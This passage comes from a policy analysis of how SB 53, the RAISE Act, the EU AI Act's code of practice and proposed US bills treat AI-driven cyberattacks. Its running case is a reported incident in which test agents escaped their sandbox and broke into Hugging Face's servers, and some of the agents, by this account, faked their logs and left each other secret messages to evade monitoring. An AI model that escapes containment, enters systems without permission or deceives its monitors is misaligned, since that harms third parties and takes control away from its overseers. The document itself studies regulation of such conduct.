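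SB 53's exclusion is wider in another respect, because it lacks SB 1047's requirement that an "ordinary person" could reasonably find the information. A technical bulletin that only specialists understand might therefore count as public. But the information must be public in a "substantially similar form", so the exclusion does not cover a plan that a model pieces together from obscure papers.

The exclusion matters mostly for weapons. The cyber clause covers a model's actions rather than the information it gives people, and a model that breaks into a company has done more than provide information, even if its method came from a textbook.

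### Thresholds that the developers write

SB 53 lets "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, decide how to determine whether their models could cause a billion-dollar cyberattack. Each developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing, among other things, the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model.

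A large developer must then comply with its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The wording of a company's policy can therefore have legal force. However, the company may change the policy at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no minimum standard for the thresholds.

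This arrangement avoids part of the difficulty with SB 1047, because developers can set thresholds that a laboratory can test. Each company decides how its tests relate to the billion dollars of damage, and no one else has to agree. Many companies also have thresholds for uplift to human attackers, which the cyber clause does not require. Since the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, it is unclear whether the state could penalize a company for ignoring one of these uplift thresholds.

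In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that outside experts could check developers' reports by testing models against published thresholds. Its amendments would have required a developer to tell the attorney general when a model first reached one of the developer's thresholds for a dangerous capability or catastrophic risk, but legislators later dropped this duty. It might have applied in August 2026, when OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, may have reached the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

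### The RAISE Act as amended

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amendment, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original text and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the same harm thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Their cyber clauses have the same condition about human oversight, and their exclusions for public information are identical. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* confirms that the two laws "utilize the same definition of catastrophic risk", so any attack outside California's definition is also outside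 New York's.

The laws differ more in how they operate. Developers in California have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. In New York they have 72 hours after determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. Both states allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York also requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds and the other matters in their frameworks, which may make vague wording harder to defend.

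### The break-in at Hugging Face

Cyberattacks by unsupervised AI agents were hypothetical until July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but while looking for answers to the test, they reached the internet, broke into parts of OpenAI's research network, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

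According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company did not intend to release, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained "limited private data". One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack went ahead. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

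Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. It knew an AI system was responsible but not which model, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 20, OpenAI traced the attack to its own test, and it said so publicly the next day. OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident".

### Testing the break-in against SB 53

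The break-in fits the cyber clause well, although it had nothing to do with weapons. OpenAI wrote that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". The company didn't learn that its models were attacking Hugging Face until more than a week after the attack began, which is hard to call meaningful supervision. A lawyer for OpenAI might argue that there was some oversight, because staff had noticed forbidden internet access in late May and had closed off some of the agents' routes in early July. Epoch AI, a research group, noted that the act would have been a serious crime if a human had committed it, though the law doesn't require that for a cyberattack.

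The models also evaded their developer's control, since OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet. The break-in therefore meets two of the definition's three descriptions of conduct, and only one is required. But it doesn't meet the harm threshold, because accounts of the incident describe no deaths or injuries and no losses near $1 billion.

The model may still have posed a catastrophic risk. The definition requires a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster, and a model that breaks into another company unprompted might do far more damage next time. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential channel for these summaries. OpenAI may have discussed the break-in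 there, but the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Incident reports have narrower conditions. SB 53 recognizes four types of critical safety incident:

1. *Access to a model's weights.* Without authorization, somebody gains access to, changes or steals the weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which amount to the model itself), and this results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so this doesn't apply.
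2. *Harm from a catastrophic risk.* Harm results from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk. On the natural reading, this means that the disaster has happened, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The break-in doesn't qualify.
3. *Loss of control.* The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control, but again nobody was hurt.
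4. *Deception.* A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

The narrowing of SB 53 in 2025 probably decided the result for loss of control. In July, the version before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also covered loss of control that damaged property, with no minimum amount, and the cost of cleaning up dozens of servers might well have qualified. By September, the committee reported, legislators had limited certain incident types to those that "actually result in harm". For loss of control, they had also excluded property damage, even when it actually occurred.

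Whether the law's deception provision applies is the hardest question to decide. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, states that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This seems too broad, because the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. KQED also points out that nobody told the models to leave the test environment. Some of the earlier misbehaviour happened in training, not in an evaluation.

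There is also evidence of deception. According to Mission Local, an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. If they did this to mislead OpenAI's monitoring, the remaining condition is that the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, so it would be awkward for the company to deny that it did. There is a good case that the break-in was reportable on this ground, but the condition is vague enough that a company could disagree in good faith.

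### What OpenAI and California said about reporting

California officials took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. METR's findings about the faked logs came out more than two weeks later. A spokesperson for the office then told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't answer the argument about deception.

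An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, according to KQED. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. Mission Local reported that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their models had entered other organizations' systems without permission, and that SB 53 did not cover those either.

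Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This is partly because a developer that reports nothing may have had no incidents, may have had only incidents below the threshold, or may be breaking the law.

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is probably right, because that bill's reporting duty covered unrequested behaviour that raised the risk of a critical harm, even without deception or injury. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, agreed that the veto had been a mistake. But the amended RAISE Act has the same four types of incident as SB 53, so a similar break-in in 2027 would raise the same doubts in New York, with less time to resolve them.

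OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, as Fortune (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported. Newsom's office told critics that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but its procedure for updates is limited. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department isn't required to review "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", the two definitions on which the Hugging Face case depended.

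## The EU AI Act and its code of practice: "cyber offence" as a systemic risk

SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out models that make human hackers more effective but can't attack alone. The European Union's rules are mostly about that kind of help. The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". A code of practice published in July 2025 lists "cyber offence" as one of four systemic risks that developers have to assess for every such model. Neither text sets a threshold in deaths or money. Under the code, each developer sets its own thresholds. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules.

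Independent experts wrote the code to help companies comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. The Commission, the EU's executive body, has confirmed that companies can use the code to demonstrate compliance. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not among them, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the wording on cyberattacks.

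### "Systemic risk" and "high-impact capabilities"

Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which roughly means from a model to the companies that build products on it and then to their customers.

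The last condition fits a faulty model inside thousands of products better than it fits hacking. If a gang uses a model to cut off a region's electricity, the damage spreads through the power grid rather than through the model's customers. At least the code's signatories can avoid this argument, because the code explicitly lists cyber offence as a systemic risk.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the definition is relative. If the best model of 2026 could break into a typical hospital's network unaided, and by 2029 a small, cheap model could do the same while the leading models did far more, the hospital would be in at least as much danger as before. But on the natural reading, the small model would not have high-impact capabilities. Newsom criticized SB 1047 for the same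 weakness when he said it ignored small models.

The Act makes the definition less fluid in practice by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the figure in California. But because of the words "specific to", the definition still depends on a counterfactual baseline that moves as ordinary models improve. If last year's ordinary models already give criminals the same help, a developer can argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced ones.

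### What counts as cyber offence

The code's entry on cyber offence covers "risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. It includes risks from models that greatly lower "the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and from those that make attacks much more damaging. Its examples are automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling.

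Lower barriers help beginners who could not previously break into anything. A skilled group can already break in, but a model that lets it attack fifty companies at once increases its impact. The code usefully mentions both, since few company policies set a threshold for expert groups. The extortion group that shuts down a power operator falls well within the code's entry on cyber offence, even though humans direct the attack and the damage is $600 million rather than $1 billion.

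The entry is mainly about uplift, but it also roughly describes an outcome ("large-scale sophisticated" attacks) and gives capabilities as examples. The code mixes its approaches further in a list of possible sources of systemic risk, where Samwald and colleagues include "offensive cyber capabilities" and the "offence-defence balance". A developer therefore has to consider what the model can do, whom it helps, how bad the results could be and how well defended the targets are. This checklist is sensible because the danger depends on all of these, but it does not indicate what level of danger is unacceptable.

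The code's note on the offence-defence balance mentions only the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors", not defenders. A developer could reasonably argue that a model that helps vendors fix their software also reduces the risk, because attackers then have fewer flaws to use. The code does not rule out this argument or explain how to weigh it.

Earlier drafts came closer to defining the risk by capability. The first, from November 2024, referred to offensive cyber capabilities such as finding or exploiting vulnerabilities, which any good assistant for penetration testers would have. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, tied those capabilities to large-scale, sophisticated attacks. Only the final version added the wording about barriers to entry and increased impact.

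That change helps to separate attack from defense in the code's wording, since "malicious actors" excludes authorized testers. It helps less when the developer assesses the model, because neither a tester nor a gang has used it yet. The patching program has the same difficulty, because automated vulnerability discovery is the code's first example of how a model could enable attacks. But the code also suggests limiting early access to vetted users, so a developer could give software vendors a head start.

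The unsupervised agent fits the "cyber offence" entry badly because it has no malicious user to enable. The code covers it better under "loss of control", another of the four listed risks, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code also lists "lawlessness" as a tendency to look for in models, defined as acting without reasonable regard to legal duties that would bind a person in the model's position. One such duty is not to enter another company's servers without permission, so "lawlessness" is the closest the code comes to an authorization test for models.

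### How a developer decides

Before releasing a model, a signatory has to go through these steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Cyber offence is always among them, along with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.
2. It writes scenarios in which each risk becomes real. For cyber offence, one might be a gang using the model to shut down a power operator. The code requires only that the number and detail of the scenarios be "appropriate".
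3. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how an attack would unfold, and estimating the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, but a word such as "moderate" will do.
4. It compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined in its own safety framework, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
5. If the risk is acceptable, it may go ahead. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then assess the risks again.

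In practice, the tiers serve as the threshold. Developers must define them in terms of the model's capabilities and make them measurable, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Developers may add other measures, such as risk estimates. For some systemic risks they may use other criteria instead of tiers, but not for cyber offence. The code therefore defines the danger by uplift and outcome, but requires developers to turn that definition into a capability threshold, which they can test before release. SB 1047 left developers to infer that they needed to do this.

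The code leaves each company to decide where each tier begins and which tier makes the risk unacceptable. One company could decide that a model that writes working exploits is too dangerous to release without safeguards, while another could reach that conclusion only once its model takes over a bank's network unaided. Each would have to justify its choice, describe the safeguards that each tier requires, and estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. Each would also have to give an unredacted copy of its framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Unlike SB 53, the code bars a company from releasing a model whose risk it considers unacceptable.

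The decision must include a safety margin. Samwald and colleagues want the margin to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and criminals who get around the safeguards. They don't say how large it should be.

They also don't set a baseline for "lowering the barriers", although two exemptions in the code compare one model with another. A developer need not secure a model against theft if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little. A developer may also treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older one if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on quick benchmarks. The developer can then skip some outside testing and publication.

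The second exemption lets developers disregard "minor increases" in capability that don't materially increase the risk. These increases could compound over time, because a new model can become the reference for the next one. The main protection is that a new reference model must itself have gone through the full assessment.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's published framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI also keeps its older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, with its High and Critical levels.

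OpenAI copied the code's entry on cyber offence nearly word for word, but replaced "includes" with "such as by" in the clause on lowering the barriers to entry. Under the code, lowering the barriers counts in its own right, whereas OpenAI's wording makes it only one way of enabling a large-scale attack. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk also includes California's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

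The company has three tiers for cyber offence:

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or "material technical assistance" to an active operation that uses known methods |
| 2 | Gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks to larger operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets |
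| 3 | Develops working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |

Tier 1 is very wide, ranging from help no better than a web search to advice that prolongs a live campaign against several organizations. Tier 2 combines uplift with capability, while Tier 3 covers only capability. A laboratory can test much of Tiers 2 and 3 on a replica of a well-protected network, although someone still has to decide what "substantial" means.

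OpenAI describes such tests as proxies that can help rule out a tier but cannot establish that a model has reached it, and it makes the final decision by "holistic judgment". It also says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, which is the right way to err.

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, but its cyber tiers have no baseline date. The "publicly available resources" in Tier 1 will presumably improve every year and may come to include other companies' models. OpenAI evidently considers a fixed baseline workable for biology, so it is odd that it doesn't use one for hacking, where public tools are changing quickly.

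The tier table also doesn't show when OpenAI would refuse to release a model. The company promises not to deploy one if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds "acceptable risk levels", so a Tier 3 model with good enough safeguards might still be deployed. The AI Office may know more, since the code entitles it to the full framework.

### The many small attacks under the code

The model has lowered the barriers to entry for ten thousand people, and this has to count as cyber offence because, under the glossary, "including", in any grammatical form, introduces "the minimum required by the term". It counts even though the many small attacks, each minor and probably crude, do not look like "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". "Attack scaling" is also one of the code's examples.

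Under the code, signatories should interpret unclear parts of the list of risks in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. This favours counting the small attacks, although a developer could read the entry as covering only barriers to large-scale, sophisticated ones. The small attacks total $2 billion, and the harm grows with the number of people who use the model, which is a typical feature of systemic risk under the code.

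The developer's better argument is that the risk must be specific to the most advanced models. Older and smaller models already help beginners who use well-known methods more than they help anyone else. If those models would have enabled nine thousand of the ten thousand attacks, the new model is responsible for $200 million of the damage. Finding that out would require careful trials.

Small attacks are more likely to go uncounted under OpenAI's framework. Its phrase "such as by" rules out the argument from the glossary, its $1 billion figure applies to a single incident, and its Tier 2 refers to organizations, not individuals. Criminals who use known methods with some technical help belong in Tier 1, the lowest. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk isn't limited to the billion-dollar incident, so the company could still consider the total harm from small attacks, but its cyber tiers don't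 require this.

### Reporting a break-in within five days

The code's rule on incidents is much broader than California's. If a signatory's model leads to a "serious cybersecurity breach", the company must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that the model was involved. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

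On its face, this covers an unsupervised agent that enters another company's servers, whatever its motives and even if it hurts and deceives no one. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' systems during a test, believing that the test allowed it. This would still be a breach, because the companies had not agreed to it. An authorized test by a security firm would presumably not be a breach.

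The difficulty is that the Act has its own definition of "serious incident", and the code provides that the Act's definitions prevail. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), draft guidance on reporting, quotes the four outcomes in that definition:

- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
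- infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A cybersecurity breach is not among these outcomes, so a company could argue that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also lead to one of them. Many breaches would, since stolen personal data could mean an infringement of data protection rights and a large clean-up bill might count as harm to property. But an agent that only looks around a system and then leaves may have caused neither. The draft guidance won't settle this because, as the law firm Freshfields points out, it covers only high-risk AI systems and not the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models.

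The break-in at Hugging Face was an easier case, because the agents obtained private data. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

OpenAI did not file a formal report about an earlier incident at RubyGems, a public registry where programmers share code. Independent researchers revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had targeted the site in May, and wrote that they had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reported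 that RubyGems had closed new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files.

If the agents caused that disruption, the breach seems serious enough to report. OpenAI had confirmed their presence on the site by September 12, so the five-day reporting period ended on September 17 at the latest. On September 18, Euractiv published the Commission's confirmation that no formal report had arrived. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, and noted that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

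An incident that does little damage may still count as a "near miss", which the code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. After a near miss, the developer may have to reassess the model and update its report to the AI Office, though without a five-day deadline. The developer still makes the first judgment about what happened. Fischer and Presta object in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies now decide "how, when, and what to report".

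### The investigations and the research exemption

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand access to a model, require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. For a company with sales of $20 billion, that is $600 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff.

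OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had entered outside organizations' systems, voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

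*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December 2026 or slip to January. On the record, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. An investigation would probably test the rules on containment and loss of control before anyone has to interpret "cyber offence", because no criminal used these models to attack anybody.

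It might also fail at the outset, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models broke out during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts a product on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

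The Commission holds that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Article 55 of the Act partly supports this, since it requires developers to address risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. OpenAI and Anthropic also accepted the point when they signed the code, which calls for measures during development, both before and after release. Their signatures can't extend the Act's reach, but they weaken any argument that nobody expected the rules to cover testing.

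The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies' lawyers can answer that this phrase refers to trials a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and that these tests were supposed to stay inside. That is probably the better reading, but it has the strange result that a company that plans a careful trial in the real world has more duties than one whose agents reach it by accident.

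The Commission's case is stronger for a model that later goes on sale, because the developer must then show that it managed the risks throughout development. This reasoning applies less to the Hugging Face break-in, because an unreleased research model carried out most of it.

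## Proposed red lines and bills that would halt or block models

The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but under the EU's code each company decides how much risk is acceptable. Since 2024, scientists, AI companies and members of the US Congress have proposed red lines that would stop a developer from training or releasing any model that crosses them. Stopping a model keeps it from everyone, including authorized testers and vendors that want to patch their software, so a poorly chosen red line does more damage than a poorly chosen threshold in a law about publishing safety policies.

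### The Beijing statement and the Seoul commitments

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in Beijing in March 2024. One of the statement's red lines is that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

This is a capability threshold that contains a harm-based definition. Evaluators could put a model in a replica of a bank's network and see whether it takes over unaided. They would then have to estimate what the same attack would cost a real bank and judge whether the loss was "serious", a term the statement doesn't quantify. The extortion group's attack doesn't cross the line because people direct it, but a model that could carry out the whole attack alone would cross it, whoever used the model. The models that broke into Hugging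 Face could perhaps have caused serious losses if they had been trying to, but nobody had to decide this because the statement isn't binding.

Two months later, 16 companies made a firmer-sounding promise in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks. The UK government explained that the frameworks would set out when a risk would be "deemed intolerable". If a company could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

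The companies choose the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors including home governments as appropriate". The signatories' home countries include the United States, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, so one country might accept a hacking ability that another considers intolerable. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The announcement's first example was help with biological and chemical weapons.

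### Red lines with yellow lines in front of them

A red line defined as a disaster gives no warning before the disaster happens. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, tried to solve this by putting a "yellow line" before each red line in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had already explained the idea. A model needs only basic testing until it crosses the yellow line, after which it needs more rigorous safety measures because it may be about to reach the red line.

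For hacking, the red line might be a model that can cut off a city's power without human help, and the yellow line a model that completes most of the steps of such an attack on a test network. The developer would have some warning and could act on a test result without forecasting a loss. But somebody still has to decide how far apart the lines should be. *Towards AI-45° Law* calls for scientific consensus on the boundaries, but there is none for cyberattacks. If models improve quickly, a single new release might cross both lines at once.

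A companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), divides the danger into "uplift" and "autonomy", where a model runs an attack itself from reconnaissance to the final objective. It therefore considers the extortion group, which the Beijing red line leaves out. For autonomy, it argues that evaluators should test the whole sequence in realistic conditions, including how the model adapts to defenders' responses. A model that can do each step in isolation may still fail when a firewall blocks its first attempt.

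The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* added 17 harder scenarios to its attack tests and introduced an exercise that sets attack against defense to patch vulnerabilities automatically. The exercise is a sensible addition because halting a model would also take the patching program away from defenders, and a test of attack skills alone can't show how much they would lose.

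The timing of a halt matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer that had signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai, jointly published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

### The FRONTIER Act and "cyber weapons"

In July 2026, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan proposed the *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill that would create a federal power to halt models. The bill takes most of its definition of "catastrophic risk" from California's SB 53, including the minimum harm of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It also keeps SB 53's clause on cyberattacks by a model with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention".

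The FRONTIER Act's weapons clause differs from SB 53's because it covers "assistance that is not publicly available" with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear "or cyber weapon". Including cyber weapons partly closes the gap that SB 53 left for attacks run by humans. Suppose the extortion group uses a zero-day exploit from a model to black out a region, causing $1.2 billion in damage instead of $600 million. SB 53's cyber clause would not apply because humans ran the attack, but the FRONTIER Act could apply if the exploit is a cyber weapon.

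The bill's definitions include neither "cyber weapon" nor "cyberattack". A self-spreading program that wipes every disk it reaches is surely a weapon. An exploit is less certain, since the hospital's testers may use the same one, and weeks of advice on which employees to deceive probably don't count. A regulator defining the term would face the same choice as the Wassenaar members. A definition based on what a cyber weapon does would include defenders' tools, while one based on its purpose would require the regulator to know who was going to use it.

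The weapons clause is also unclear about whether help available from another company's model counts as publicly available. The bill copies SB 53's exclusion for public information, under which a rival's model doesn't count as a public source. But the weapons clause has its own test, "not publicly available", without that qualification. A company could argue that its model's help is publicly available because anyone can download an open-weight model that gives the same help. The plain-language summary in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) says "not otherwise publicly available", which doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

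The bill also weighs a model's benefits against its risk, which SB 1047 did not explicitly require. Risk mitigation is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both. If a model has a 2 percent chance of contributing to a $10 billion attack, the expected harm is $200 million, so the model would pass if it also saved software vendors $300 million by finding flaws in their products. The benefits don't have to relate to security, so a model with the same risk that is worth billions to advertisers would also pass, even if it did nothing for the victims of an attack.

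Developers would set their own risk thresholds, as in California, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for their frameworks. Licensed private organizations would assess the largest developers. Congress would therefore define the harm, and the under secretary could decide how precisely developers must translate it into testable terms.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development or deployment if the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to a summary on the legislation-tracking site BillTrack50. The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, "imminent" adds almost nothing, because a risk is only the chance of a disaster, and a model can pose a "present" risk of a disaster that is years away. A judge would probably give the word some meaning, but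 the bill doesn't specify how soon the attack has to be.

Many small attacks don't count, because the harm must come from a single incident. Unsupervised agents are covered more fully than in California, because "loss of control of such model" is a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would therefore have qualified.

### Bills that leave the line to a regulator

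By December 2026, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, and there were also two stronger bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which the Targeted News Service dates to December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organizations doing the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Under both bills, the regulator would in practice set the limit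 on a model's hacking ability.

A regulator can revise a test each year, while Congress might take a decade to revise a definition, but regulators can be slow too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes another federal proposal for relying on "measurement and definitions that do not exist". It says that even cyber capability has no agreed evaluation methods, and that the proposal would have a government center develop them later with the companies it measures. It also notes that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

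Under the SAFE AI Act, the secretary would be able to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. During that period, the secretary might have to decide whether to stop a model before any standards existed for judging it.

The draft would let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, require companies to adhere to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which avoids the need to define a dangerous level. For example, CAISI might forbid a developer's next model from completing attacks more than twice as long as its last model could. Nobody would have to estimate the damage from a blackout, although developers would argue about the choice of test. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This suits the case of the unsupervised agent better than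 anything in the state laws, because the owner of the servers could hold the developer liable without 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to a November 2026 article in Reason magazine. According to the article's headline, the bill would criminalize today's AI. This is a common risk with lists of traits, because a trait that sounds alarming when legislators write the list may be ordinary by the time the law takes effect.

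The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the bill would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models, and that its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face break-in. In September, when a Senate kill switch bill was about to be introduced, senators expected none of the AI bills before them to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

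### Could harm trigger a halt between states?

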